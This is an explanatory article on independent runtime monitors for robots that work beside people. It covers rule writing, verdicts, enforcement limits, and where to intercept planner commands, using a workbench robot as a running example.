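# Independent runtime monitors for robots that work with people

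## What a runtime monitor does and why people and robots need different treatment

A runtime monitor watches a system while it works and checks what happens against explicit rules. In a robot, it often checks the actions requested by the *planner*, the component that decides what the robot does next, before any motor turns. If an action would break a rule, the robot does something safer instead, such as slowing down or stopping. Some monitors also watch the people nearby, since a shared workplace has rules for them too.

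Consider a mobile robot with an arm that brings parts and tools to a human worker at an assembly bench. Four rules apply there:

- The robot slows as the worker comes closer (the slow-down rule).
- The robot hands over a tool only when the worker is at the handover point (the handover rule).
- The worker stays out of a marked zone on the floor while the arm moves (the marked-zone rule).
- Only the supervisor restarts the line after a pause (the restart rule).

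The slow-down and handover rules apply to the robot, and the marked-zone and restart rules apply to people. A monitor can block a robot's action before it happens, but it can only observe what a person does and then change what the robot does or alert someone.

### From a request to a motion

The planner may be a classical program that searches for a sequence of steps, a learned policy (a neural network that maps sensor readings to movements) or a language model. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces how language models have gained more direct control of robots. At first they chose among ready-made skills, and later wrote programs that called the robot's functions. In evaluations in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 issued low-level robot commands directly.

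In the scheme that Dong and colleagues describe, surrounding software combines the planner's output with the latest observation to produce a command, which the robot's controllers and motors then execute. A *proposed action* is an action that the planner has requested and the robot has not yet begun. A monitor has to act in that interval to prevent the action. A request with a recognisable meaning, such as "hand over the wrench", is easier to judge because a rule can refer to it directly. A stream of small joint movements is harder to judge because someone first has to work out which movements amount to a handover.

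### Why checks before deployment leave a gap

Engineers already test robots and sometimes prove things about their software, but both methods can miss problems. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) explain that a proof usually concerns a model of the system, because a proof about the real implementation would be intractable, and the implementation may behave slightly differently from the model. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the environment, and adequate tests need a description of the environment that may not exist. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) add that simulated tests use simplified models, so even a perfect result does not guarantee reliability in the real world. The designers of the bench robot might simulate a thousand approaches by the worker and still miss the case where a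 trolley blocks the aisle and the worker squeezes past on the robot's blind side. A monitor checks the run that is actually taking place, so nobody has to predict that case in advance. This is why Leucker and Schallhart liken a monitor in the finished system to "testing forever".

Tests also measure only what somebody chose to score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a simulated factory contest in which robots assemble kits of parts. Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues pointed out in *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition* (2020) that a robot could endanger or even hit people in the contest and still get the highest score. They added a monitor for the distance between robot and human, based on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. Their settings required a distance of at least 2.6 metres plus the distance the person covers in 2.5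 seconds and the distance the robot covers in one second. For a person walking at one metre per second and a robot moving at half that speed, this comes to 5.6 metres. The monitor needed the two speeds and the distance, but not the contestants' source code.

Proof is still useful because a monitor can be small enough to prove things about even when the planner is not. In *LeanSafeHRC*, Rashid (2026) wrote the decision logic of a monitor for human-robot collaboration in Lean 4, a language that can run code and check proofs about that same code. One proved property is that the monitor never lets the robot simply continue once it has classed the situation as unsafe. However, the proofs take the sensor readings as given, and whoever installs the system must choose the safe distances.

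How far a monitor narrows the gap depends on its rules and its sensors. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) accepts that no training will cover every situation, and treats checks during operation as a final layer that complements safe design. But it also argues that a robot with open-ended tasks faces hazards that nobody can list in full, such as handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. The bench is an easier case because its tasks are few and people can write down most of what matters. But a monitor with only the four rules above would still let a robot hand over the wrong tool at the right place.

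### Events, traces, rules and verdicts

*Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) defines an *event* as any observation about the system and a *trace* as the finite sequence of events from one run. At the bench, "worker reaches handover point", "planner requests handover" and "arm starts" are events. The choice of events limits what a monitor can check. For example, if the restart button produces the same event whoever presses it, no monitor can apply the restart rule.

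A *rule* is a checkable statement of what the robot or a person must, may or must not do in given conditions. Formally, it defines the set of traces that comply with it. A *verdict* is the monitor's answer for an event or an action. Leucker and Schallhart use three values: true, false and inconclusive. The third is needed because a rule that has not been broken yet may still be broken later. If nobody has entered the marked zone by noon, "satisfied" would be premature, since the worker may still enter it at one o'clock. A monitor should give a final verdict as soon as every possible continuation of the trace leads to the same verdict, and not before. For a rule of the form "this must never happen", such a monitor can report a violation, but it cannot report lasting success while a violation remains possible.

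Whether a proposed action is allowed is a narrower question with a definite answer. If τ is the trace so far, *a* is the proposed action and *P* is the set of traces that comply with the rule, the monitor checks whether τ*a*, the old trace with the new action at its end, belongs to *P*. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this check the core of its account of enforcement. The check cannot depend on what may happen later, so "allowed" means that the action breaks no rule now.

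### Reporting a violation and preventing one

*Runtime verification* usually means detecting violations and reporting them. *Runtime enforcement* also includes intervening. Usage varies, and Bartocci and colleagues warn that some people take "monitoring" to imply interaction with the system and "verification" to mean passive observation. The contest monitor of Ferrando and colleagues is an example of runtime verification. When the robot came too close to a simulated worker, the monitor logged an error but did not intervene. That is enough for scoring a contest, but it would not protect a real worker.

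An enforcer may halt the system, drop an action, delay it or insert one that nobody requested. Sarwar and colleagues use a car's cruise control to show why accepting or rejecting each request may not be enough. The car starts 95 metres behind another and must stay more than 10 metres away, but a faulty controller keeps asking for acceleration. Without an enforcer, the gap shrinks below the limit. The enforcer delays the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds and blocks a later one. It also inserts two commands of its own, one at 5.22 seconds to hold speed and one at 10.67 seconds to slow down, because at those moments the danger came from the passage of time and there was no bad request to refuse.

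The slow-down rule is similar. If a worker takes two steps towards a robot driving at a permitted speed, that speed can become too high even though the planner has issued no new command. The monitor needs a *fallback action*, which the robot carries out instead of the planner's command. Rashid orders the possible responses by severity: continue, reduce speed, protective stop, emergency stop. A warning distance and a shorter stopping distance set the basic level of risk. Excessive speed or contact force can raise that level but never lower it, and an emergency signal raises it to the maximum. The monitor then selects the mildest response that the level permits, so the robot slows but does not stop when a worker is at the edge of the warning area.

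### What a monitor can block and what it can only see

All these interventions act on the robot. Basin and colleagues distinguish *controllable* actions, which an enforcement mechanism can prevent, from *only observable* ones, such as the tick of a clock. One of their policies bars anyone from logging in for three time units after a failed attempt. A monitor can enforce it by refusing logins during that period. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request. It is violated when the time runs out, and a mechanism that can only stop the system cannot prevent that. Roughly, such a mechanism can enforce a rule only if it can block the action that completes each violation.

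The monitor can't prevent a worker's step, just as it can't prevent a clock tick. If a worker steps into the marked zone while the arm is moving, the marked-zone rule is already broken when the monitor detects the step. The monitor can then stop the arm, which may well prevent an injury. A companion rule says that the arm must not start while anyone is in the zone. The monitor can prevent violations of this rule by blocking the start. The companion rule protects a worker who is already inside but not one who walks in later, so the bench needs both rules.

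The restart rule falls in between. Nobody can stop a visitor from pressing the button, but if the button only sends a request to the line's software, the monitor can check who pressed it and block the restart. A locked gate around the marked zone would work similarly, because the system would control the lock. Designers can sometimes make a human rule depend on something the system controls, though this is less convenient.

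Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, refine the division into four kinds of action, and the bench has an example of each:

| Kind of action | What the monitor can do | Example at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Block it or insert it | A change in the robot's speed |
| Suppressible | Block it only | A handover, which the planner must request |
| Insertable | Insert it only | An emergency stop, which the monitor can trigger but must not cancel when a person has pressed the button |
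| Observable | Neither | A step by the worker |

A monitor's second limit, besides control, is information. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people may rely on AI systems, notes that a safeguard can base its decisions only on what it observes. This matters more for people than for robots because a robot's planner sends its requests in a fixed format, while the monitor has to infer a worker's position, and sometimes identity, from sensors.

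Some monitors check human behaviour. Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2015) presents one for a robot that assists people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), the robot checks what the patient and caregiver do against prohibitions and obligations. For example, if the patient yells, the robot cannot veto the yelling, but it responds with an action based on medical guidelines.

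### A handover allowed and a handover refused

Suppose the planner sends a request for the arm to hand over a torque wrench. The request goes to the monitor, which sits between the planner and the arm's controller. The latest position event places the worker at the handover point, so the monitor returns the verdict "allowed" and forwards the request. The controller accepts it, the monitor records that a handover is under way, and the arm extends.

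Ten minutes later the planner makes the same request while the worker is at a shelf across the aisle. This time the verdict is "violated", so the controller never receives the request. The fallback is to keep the arm still and the gripper closed. The monitor must also tell the planner that it has refused the request. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) explains that if a monitor silently discards a request in ROS 2, a widely used software platform for robots, the component that sent it keeps waiting for a reply. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) sets a similar requirement for military robots. When the governor intervenes, it must notify the planning system, so that the system can replan, and advise the human operator. At the bench, the planner might then wait or have the arm fetch the next part.

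The monitor can refuse a handover only until it has been accepted. If the worker walks off after the arm has started moving, the monitor has to cancel the handover. Holding back the arm's progress messages would hide the motion from the planner without stopping it.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando ran this kind of monitor on a simulated mobile robot with an arm. Their rules let the robot drive only with the arm folded or in a compact carrying position, and forbade new arm movements and gripper openings during a drive. In the first run, the monitor allowed a request to drive five metres with the arm folded but blocked a request to unfold the arm on the way, and the robot continued to its destination. In the second run, the robot was carrying a box and received a request to open the gripper after two metres. The monitor kept the gripper shut, whereas without it the robot released the box mid-drive.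 These two scripted scenarios show that the monitor can stop one action while letting another continue, but they included no people and so did not test how it handles a worker who moves unpredictably.

### Origins

The idea is older than robot software. A safety interlock, such as a switch on a guard door, cuts a machine's power when someone opens the door. Control engineers later paired complex controllers with simple, well-verified ones that could take over, as in the Simplex architecture, which *CIPS* (2026) classes as a form of runtime enforcement. Arkin and colleagues' governor applied a separate veto to the use of lethal force, and *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that it is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. Other researchers built monitors into robot middleware, the software that carries messages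 between a robot's components. ROSRV was an early example, followed by ROSMonitoring, the framework used for both the contest monitor and the simulated drives. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) tested a separate enforcement subsystem for ethical rules on a real humanoid robot in a rehabilitation setting and found that it added negligible runtime overhead.

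## Writing rules for the robot and for the people around it

The four bench rules are written for people. "The robot slows as the worker comes closer" doesn't specify how close, how slow or how soon, and a monitor needs all three to return a verdict. Engineers typically turn such a sentence into a checkable rule in five steps. They analyse the hazards, set a safety limit, choose quantities the sensors can measure, write the rule formally and decide what the robot does when it is about to break the rule.

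### From a possible injury to a number

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis to a warehouse robot at Amazon Robotics. The method starts from unacceptable losses and works back to the commands that could cause them. One loss is the injury or death of a worker, and one hazard that could lead to it is a robot driving fast near people. For this hazard, Negri limits the robot to 1.0 metre per second within two metres of a person and 0.5 within one metre. Negri then looks for missing, late or wrong commands that would break the limit, such as one that slows the robot to only 1.5 metres per second when a person is already within two metres. Each requirement then gets a pass mark. For example, the stop command must follow within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside the braking distance in 95% of cases,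 and within 150 milliseconds in all of them.

A requirement can fail to prevent its hazard without anyone noticing. Negri's traceability table pairs the missing slow-down command with a requirement that the robot drop to 0.5 metres per second when its perception degrades or meets unfamiliar input. A robot with working sensors could meet that requirement and still pass a worker at 1.8 metres per second, because none of the eight requirements restates the speed limits. The framework is a proposal that hasn't yet had its field trials, so the gap may close. But whoever writes the bench rules should also check whether each requirement in such a table would prevent the hazard beside it.

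Some hazards come from the interaction between robot and person. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework*, looked for them with HAZOP, a technique in which analysts apply guide words such as "no" or "later" to each step of a task and ask what would follow. For the step in which the robot presents its gripper to the user, "later" means the user has stopped paying attention and the gripper may hit them, a hazard the analysts rated as serious. The handover rule at the bench has the same weakness, since the worker can stand at the handover point and look the other way. For a mobile platform with an arm, the analysis produced 100 entries involving some degree of harm, from which the team derived 13 *invariants*, conditions that must hold at all times.

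A limit also has to refer to something the monitor can observe. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives an exact test: if two histories look the same to the monitor but the rule requires different answers for them, no monitor with that input can always be right. If the bench's floor scanner reports only whether somebody is within two metres, a worker at 1.8 metres and a worker at 0.8 metres look the same, and the monitor cannot apply Negri's two speeds. It could hold the robot to 0.5 metres per second throughout, which is safe but slower than necessary. Filtering can cause a similar problem. If a rule accepts an approval from "the last six events" and a designer drops routine events from the monitor's input, old approvals look recent.

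### Why a monitor needs a warning region

A monitor that intervenes only when a lower speed limit takes effect is too late, because the robot needs time to brake. Suppose the bench robot follows Negri's limits and drives at 2.0 metres per second towards a worker who walks towards it at 1.0. It must slow to 1.0 metre per second by the time they are two metres apart. If the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot then slows by one metre per second each second, the robot covers 1.7 metres before it reaches the lower speed, and the worker covers 1.1. So the monitor must intervene while they are still 4.8 metres apart.

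SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, is a method and a tool for deriving rules with this kind of lead. Masson and colleagues illustrate it with a robot whose arm must be folded whenever the platform moves at a speed of *V*₀ or more. They divide the speed into three bands, the middle one being a margin just below *V*₀. Together with the two arm positions, this gives six states. One is catastrophic, and three are *warning states*, from which a single step could lead to it:

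| | Slow | Just below *V*₀ | *V*₀ or faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arm folded** | Safe | Warning: lock the arm | Warning: lock the arm |
| **Arm extended** | Safe | Warning: brake | Catastrophic |

The folded arm in the middle band counts as a warning state because the arm could unfold at the same moment the robot speeds up. The interventions in the table follow from the team's model, in which the brake keeps the speed below *V*₀ and the lock keeps a folded arm folded. The strategy in their slides swaps the two interventions, apparently by mistake, since the lock has no effect on an extended arm in the same model.

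Braking in all three warning states would be just as safe, but the robot could then never drive fast, even with its arm folded. SMOF therefore also requires *permissiveness*, meaning that the robot can still do its work. In the basic version, the catastrophic state must be unreachable and every other state must stay reachable. With two interventions, each warning state can have the brake, the lock, both or neither, which makes 64 possible strategies. The tool searches these as a tree. It tests partial strategies with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, and abandons branches that cannot work.

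Sometimes no strategy passes both tests. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, this often happens because every harmless state is required to stay reachable. Engineers can instead specify what the robot's tasks need, and *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* reports that this allows more strategies. The bench robot must be able to approach slowly and extend its arm, but it doesn't need to move fast past an occupied bench, and giving up that ability may make a safe strategy possible. LAAS-CNRS has applied SMOF to a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock.

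A rule can have a margin only if the monitor can measure the approach to a violation. It can do this for speed, which rises gradually, but not for the identity of the person at the restart button. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* sets out when a margin can exist and offers an alternative when it cannot. For the restart rule, the practical solution is to hold the request until the monitor has checked who made it. Margins also depend on sensor accuracy. Machin and colleagues, in a 2014 paper on the method, assume perfect sensors, but if the bench scanner can misplace a worker by 30 centimetres, the designer has to add at least that much to the 4.8 metres.

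### Four ways to write the same rule

Once the limit and the observations are fixed, the rule needs a form that software can evaluate. The marked-zone rule looks like this in four common ones:

| Form | The marked-zone rule |
|---|---|
| Temporal logic | G ¬(arm_moving ∧ worker_in_zone), where G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not" |
| State machine | An entry while the arm moves leads to the state "worker violation"; an arm start while the zone is occupied leads to "robot violation" |
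| Prohibition | not-while((worker, occupy, marked zone), (robot, move, arm)) |
| If, then, unless | IF the worker is in the zone AND the arm is moving THEN stop the arm UNLESS the arm is already withdrawing IN WHICH CASE finish slowly AND sound a warning |

These versions are not equivalent. The temporal formula becomes false whenever a moving arm and a worker are in the zone together, whether the worker walked in or the arm started up beside them. That is enough to stop the arm, but not to record who broke a rule. The state machine separates the two cases by the order of events, and a temporal formula can too if the designer adds "worker enters" and "arm starts" as events. The prohibition specifies which people and robots it concerns. The last form specifies how the robot should respond, but does not classify anything the worker did as a violation. It is enough for a monitor that only controls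 the robot, but one that also records human violations needs one of the other forms as well.

Temporal logic suits rules about order and deadlines, as well as the handover rule, which becomes G(handover_starts → worker_at_point). The restart rule is easier to read as a state machine with two states, "running" and "paused", in which only the supervisor's request leads from "paused" back to "running".

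A state machine can block permitted actions after a refused request, a problem Ferrando describes for software agents. Suppose a visitor presses the restart button and the monitor refuses the request. If the attempt moves the state machine into a permanent "violated" state in which the monitor blocks everything, the supervisor can't restart the line either. The state machine should stay in "paused" after a refused attempt, and a separate log should record the attempt. Resetting the state machine instead may erase facts that still matter, such as an earlier approval.

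Designers can write different rules in different languages. Ferrando's example is an agent that repairs computer systems. One monitor uses temporal logic to check that an approval and a recent backup point precede each repair, while an ordinary program checks where the agent sends its report. Each receives only the data it needs, and a common layer translates their outputs into permit, reject, inconclusive or error. At the bench, a numerical check for speed could work alongside a state machine for restarts. Somebody must decide in advance what happens when one of them returns no result in time.

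### One norm for people and robots

A second mobile robot at the bench should keep out of the marked zone for the same reason as the worker. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) shows how to write such a norm once and apply it to both. Its norms combine roles, actions and objects with qualifiers such as *must*, *must-not*, *before*, *at* and *use*. For example, before((buyer, pay, money), (buyer, receive, goods)) requires the buyer to pay before receiving the goods. A separate *grounding* then links each role to a person or robot, each action to concrete behaviours and each object to a physical thing. Designers can define other qualifiers, such as "not-while" in the table, as long as they specify which sequences of events comply.

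Tomic and colleagues tried this with a children's game in which a runner must visit letters on the floor and say a word that begins with each one while a catcher gives chase. Two robots played in one version, and a child took over as runner in another. Only the link between the role and the player had to change. The norm that the runner must stand at the letter while saying the word stayed the same. The catcher tracked the runner using radio tags in the floor and a tag reader, which was under the robot runner or in a special shoe worn by the child.

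Some visitors to the bench may not be wearing such a shoe. For the second robot, "enters the zone" can mean a navigation request, which the monitor can refuse, but for the worker it has to mean a scanner or camera reading, with the uncertainty of observing people. The shared norm guarantees only that both count as entering the same zone. The framework also gives each person or robot exactly one role at a time, which is awkward in a small workshop. A supervisor who fills in at the bench becomes a "worker" and loses the right to restart the line, unless someone changes the grounding or writes a role that combines the two.

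### Rules with exceptions: SLEEC@run.time

Rules for robots that work among people tend to collect exceptions, and SLEEC rules have a syntax for them. The name stands for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns the rules cover. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presents SLEEC@run.time, which enforces these rules while a robot works. A rule has the form IF condition THEN obligation, followed by any number of exceptions of the form UNLESS condition IN WHICH CASE obligation. An optional SCOPE limits the rule to a setting such as mealtime, much as a task safety contract attaches conditions to a single task. An obligation can start AFTER a delay, or it can be due WITHIN a set time, with an OTHERWISE clause that says what to do if the deadline is missed.

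Later exceptions take priority, but only if all the earlier ones apply too. With a condition *C*₀ and exceptions *C*₁ and *C*₂, the system selects an obligation as follows:

- *O*₀ if *C*₀ holds and *C*₁ does not
- *O*₁ if *C*₀ and *C*₁ hold and *C*₂ does not
- *O*₂ if all three hold

Chained exceptions are easy to get wrong. Suppose the slow-down rule reads: IF a person is within two metres THEN drive at no more than 1.0 metre per second, UNLESS the person is within one metre IN WHICH CASE no more than 0.5, UNLESS someone calls for a stop IN WHICH CASE stop. If a worker shouts "stop" from 1.5 metres away, the first exception does not apply and the system never checks the second. The robot keeps driving, so the stop needs its own rule.

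The system's own scenario contains a similar case. A humanoid robot that supports people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre follows nine rules. Three cover the start of a training session, including what to do when the patient wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm. Two cover the training itself, two cover meals, and two cover requests at any time for patient data or for food between meals. During training, if the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want, and if they also have physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. By the formal definition, a patient who completes every repetition and then reports pain gets the next exercise. The designers chose this order to avoid needless interruptions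 and leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary control software, so the patient's safety also depends on that software.

Enforcement runs in a loop. One component reads the robot's sensors and turns the readings into conditions, so that 26 degrees or more becomes "too warm". When a condition changes, a second component runs one step of a formal model that contains all the rules and returns the obligations that now apply. A third translates these into tasks, which the robot's own behaviour manager carries out in place of what it had planned. Designers can check the model for conflicts beforehand, such as a state in which the robot would have to both open and close the same door, and can load new rules while the robot is running. Unlike a monitor that only withholds commands, this one relies on the robot's software to carry out these tasks.

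The system selected the expected obligation in all 750 test cases, which combined conditions at random. This shows that the translation from rules to model is correct. Because the tests simulated both the sensing and the actions, they do not show that the robot would recognise a patient in pain. They also do not show that the nine rules are the right ones. The four experts who reviewed the rules were all academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC methods, and no nurse or patient took part.

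The system took 76.1 milliseconds on average, and 104 at most, to produce the resulting obligation after a condition changed. This delay is unnoticeable in a greeting. At the bench, where the robot and worker may approach each other at three metres per second, the gap between them would shrink by about 23 centimetres during the average delay, and the warning region should allow for that distance. Running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, but stayed modest for rule sets of realistic size. These timings come from a small wheeled robot connected to a workstation. The demonstration on the humanoid robot ARI covered only the training rule and left out time limits, including the one-minute rest.

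### Turning written rules into monitors

Factories and laboratories already have safety rules, but mostly in manuals. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, use a language model to translate such text into monitors for laboratory robots. The model has to fill in six fields. For a warning not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (bleach), they are:

- **Type of constraint:** chemical incompatibility
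- **Substances:** hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite
- **Actions that trigger the check:** pour, transfer, mix
- **Condition:** the target container must not already hold an incompatible substance
- **Severity:** high
- **Response:** block

A compiler then selects a ready-made check for that type of constraint and fills in the details. It rejects entries with missing fields, unknown substances or conditions it cannot handle. The language model is not used while the robot is running, so its mistakes at least stay the same during operation, and people can check for them before the robot moves.

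Yang and colleagues trained the model on 812 examples, made up of 203 rules and their paraphrases. On rules from a source not used in training, it identified the actions that should trigger a check fairly well, scoring 79.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and unnecessary actions. It reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time, though some of the mismatches may be harmless, because automatic scoring can treat "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different. With the resulting monitors, 23.8% of simulated runs contained an unsafe event, compared with 39.5% for monitors written by the same model before this training. The comparison does not show how much safer the robot is than it would be without a monitor.

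A separate test used 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. The monitors caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios. Monitors built from human-written labels caught 54, so translation errors account for 13 of the 29 misses. The other 16 involved hazards for which the system has no type of check, such as reactions that give off heat. In simulated laboratory tasks, the monitors changed less than 0.5% of the robot's control steps and did not reduce task success. But the safety layer itself counted the violations in those runs, so the count leaves out any hazard the layer could not recognise.

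With error rates like these, an expert has to check each translated rule before a robot uses it, especially the rule's condition. Suppose the bench manual says "keep clear of the arm during operation". The model might correctly produce a zone rule for the worker that applies whenever the arm moves, but how far away "clear" is and whether a paused arm is "in operation" would still be guesses. The expert should also look for sentences in the manual that produced no rule, because no error message will flag them.

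### What a monitor cannot check

Even a perfectly translated rule may be impossible to check by observation. A monitor can refute "the worker never enters the zone while the arm moves" by observing one such entry. It can confirm "the robot eventually helps the worker" by observing one act of help, but no finite observation can refute this rule, because a robot that hasn't helped for an hour might still help in the next minute. A monitor can neither confirm nor refute "the robot eventually answers every request", because an open request may still be answered and a new one may always follow.

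The usual way to make an omission detectable is to set a deadline. One of the mealtime rules in SLEEC@run.time requires the robot to wake a sleeping patient gently within five minutes and otherwise to alert a nurse. At the bench, a monitor can check "brings the part within two minutes of the request" in the same way. Rules for people need deadlines too, because a monitor can record that a worker failed to return the torque wrench only if the rule states when it was due. A deadline lets the monitor detect a failure but doesn't ensure that help arrives, and somebody has to justify the time limit.

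*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) proves that an observer cannot always tell whether a robot will follow a non-trivial rule when it deals with another robot, even if the observer knows the robot's program, internal state and situation. A rule is *non-trivial* if, in some situation, the robot can send either a message that complies or one that does not. For every such rule, the proof rules out a module that always answers yes or no correctly, for all robots, using no more computing power than a robot has. It assumes that robots can read the programs of the robots they address and can call the module themselves.

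Suppose someone builds a robot that, before sending a message, queries the module about whether a robot with the recipient's program would comply in this situation. It sends the forbidden message if the answer is yes and the permitted one if the answer is no. When this robot meets a copy of itself, the query is about its own behaviour, and either answer is wrong. So the module cannot exist, even as a device that is not a computer program.

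A companion theorem covers robots with unlimited memory. Such a robot could behave well while it runs an arbitrary program in the background, then misbehave if that program ever finishes. To know whether the robot will always comply, an observer would have to know whether the program finishes, which no algorithm can determine in general.

Both results are about predicting the behavior of all robots in all situations, so they do not rule out a proof for one particular robot with a simple program. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that observers cannot in general rely on an ethical governor, which they define as a means of verifying that robots will always interact ethically. Their conclusion does not apply to a governor like that of Arkin and colleagues, which examines an action the robot has already proposed. In the proof, the module has to work out from the program which of two messages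 the robot will send. A monitor between the planner and the controller receives the message before it is sent, so it can refuse the forbidden one however the planner chose it, as long as the rule depends only on the message and on facts the monitor can observe.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest restricting either the properties or the programs. The bench can restrict the properties. A monitor still can't check "Treat the worker considerately", because no measurement of a proposed action shows whether it follows that rule. It can check "Drive no faster than 1.0 metre per second within two metres of a person" using only a distance and a speed, without any information about the planner's program.

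## Where to place the monitor in the robot's software

A monitor can apply that speed limit only at a point in the software where the requested speed is available. It must apply the handover rule at a different point, where the request is still recognisable as a handover.

A monitor can intervene at any of five points: the instruction, the plan, the actions, the motor commands, and the power to the motors. For example, when a worker instructs the bench robot to bring a torque wrench, the planner turns the instruction into a plan to fetch the wrench, drive to the bench, and hand it over. The robot carries out each step as an action, and each action produces many motor commands.

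### Five points of interception

| Point | What the monitor can see | How fast it must answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The purpose of the task and who it is for | Within seconds, as the robot has not started | How the robot will do the task |
| Plan | All the steps and their order | Within seconds, before the first step | Changes after planning |
| Single action | One named request and the current situation | Within a fraction of a second, or the robot keeps pausing | Events during the action |
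| Motor command | Speeds, directions and forces | Within one control cycle, often a few milliseconds | The purpose of the movement |
| Hardware stop | A broken light beam or a pressed button | Within a guaranteed maximum time | Who caused the signal, and why |

A check on the instruction can stop a bad task before the robot plans anything. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check, SafeGate. A language model lists hazards related to the task, the surroundings and the person being served, and a program with fixed rules then decides. The program rejects commands, such as throwing a knife at someone, that carry a severe hazard nothing could prevent. If vital information is missing or a hazard matches none of its templates, it asks a human. Otherwise it authorises the task. The rules cover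 only the hazards that the language model has listed, so the program misses any that the model overlooks.

A harmless instruction can also become dangerous later, for example when somebody walks into the aisle. SafeGate therefore attaches a "task safety contract" to each authorised task. The contract contains conditions that must hold throughout the task, preconditions for particular actions and conditions for aborting.

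*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks the robot's plan. A language model that never receives the user's messages uses general safety rules and a map of the surroundings to write temporal-logic formulas for the current scene. A state machine built from these formulas checks the planned steps in order. If the plan breaks a formula, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that complies. At the bench, a check like this could catch a plan that unfolds the arm before the robot drives. But after the planner finishes, the worker may leave the handover point and be across the aisle when the wrench arrives.

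The handover rule therefore needs a check on each individual action. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) describes this check as deciding whether a proposed action should go ahead given the current state and constraints, and recording enough to reconstruct the decision later.

Checks on motor commands cover every movement, whichever component requested it. In *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025), the software of a puzzle-solving robot arm keeps each joint 5 or 10 degrees away from its limit and stops the arm if it meets an external force above 5 newtons. A limit like this can interrupt normal work if the monitor has no information about the purpose of a movement. For example, a worker who takes a wrench from the gripper also pulls on the arm, so the bench robot might stop at every handover.

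A hardware stop can work even when the planner's software has failed. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a work cell with a light curtain across its open side. When anything breaks the beam, including the robot itself, a safety-rated controller sends a stop command, and the robot is not allowed to move again until someone resets the system by hand. The curtain's position depends on the total reaction time. If the robot takes half a second to stop after the beam is broken, a worker walking at one metre per second covers half a metre in that time.

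Cutting the power is not always safe. The robot in this cell walks on two legs and would fall over without power, so it has to keep balancing while it stops, using software that nobody has certified for this purpose. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a monitor to predict whether such a stop would succeed, so that it can intervene while one is still possible. The bench robot has wheels and is less likely to fall over, but *Physical AI* (2026) warns that removing power may also release a load. If the gripper opens without power, an emergency stop could drop the wrench on the worker's foot. IEC 60204-1 generally allows two kinds of emergency stop. Category 0 removes the power at once, and category 1 brakes the robot under power first. Even with category 1, the gripper would need a mechanism that holds the wrench after the power is off.

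### A message proxy between planner and controller

A *message proxy* receives messages meant for another component and decides whether to pass them on. In ROS, a robot's software consists of separate programs called nodes. A node publishes messages on a named channel, called a *topic*, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. In the first version of ROS, a central node called the Master tells subscribers where to find publishers, and the nodes then communicate directly.

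ROSRV, which Huang, Erdogan and colleagues describe in *ROSRV*, inserts a monitor at the moment the nodes find each other:

1. A replacement called RVMaster listens where nodes expect the Master, and a firewall hides the real one.
2. The planner registers as a publisher of arm commands, and RVMaster stores its address.
3. The arm's controller subscribes to these commands, and RVMaster gives it the monitor's address instead of the planner's.
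4. The monitor receives each command and forwards, changes or drops it.

The monitor can be added without changing the planner or the controller. Huang and colleagues tested one on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun that could shoot the vehicle. The monitor tracked the gun's angle and dropped the trigger message whenever the gun pointed at the vehicle. With just over ten nodes, monitoring delayed messages by a few milliseconds.

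RVMaster can also restrict who publishes on a topic. At the bench, it could accept restart requests only from the supervisor's console. However, it identifies computers by their network addresses, which an attacker can fake, and it cannot identify the person at the console.

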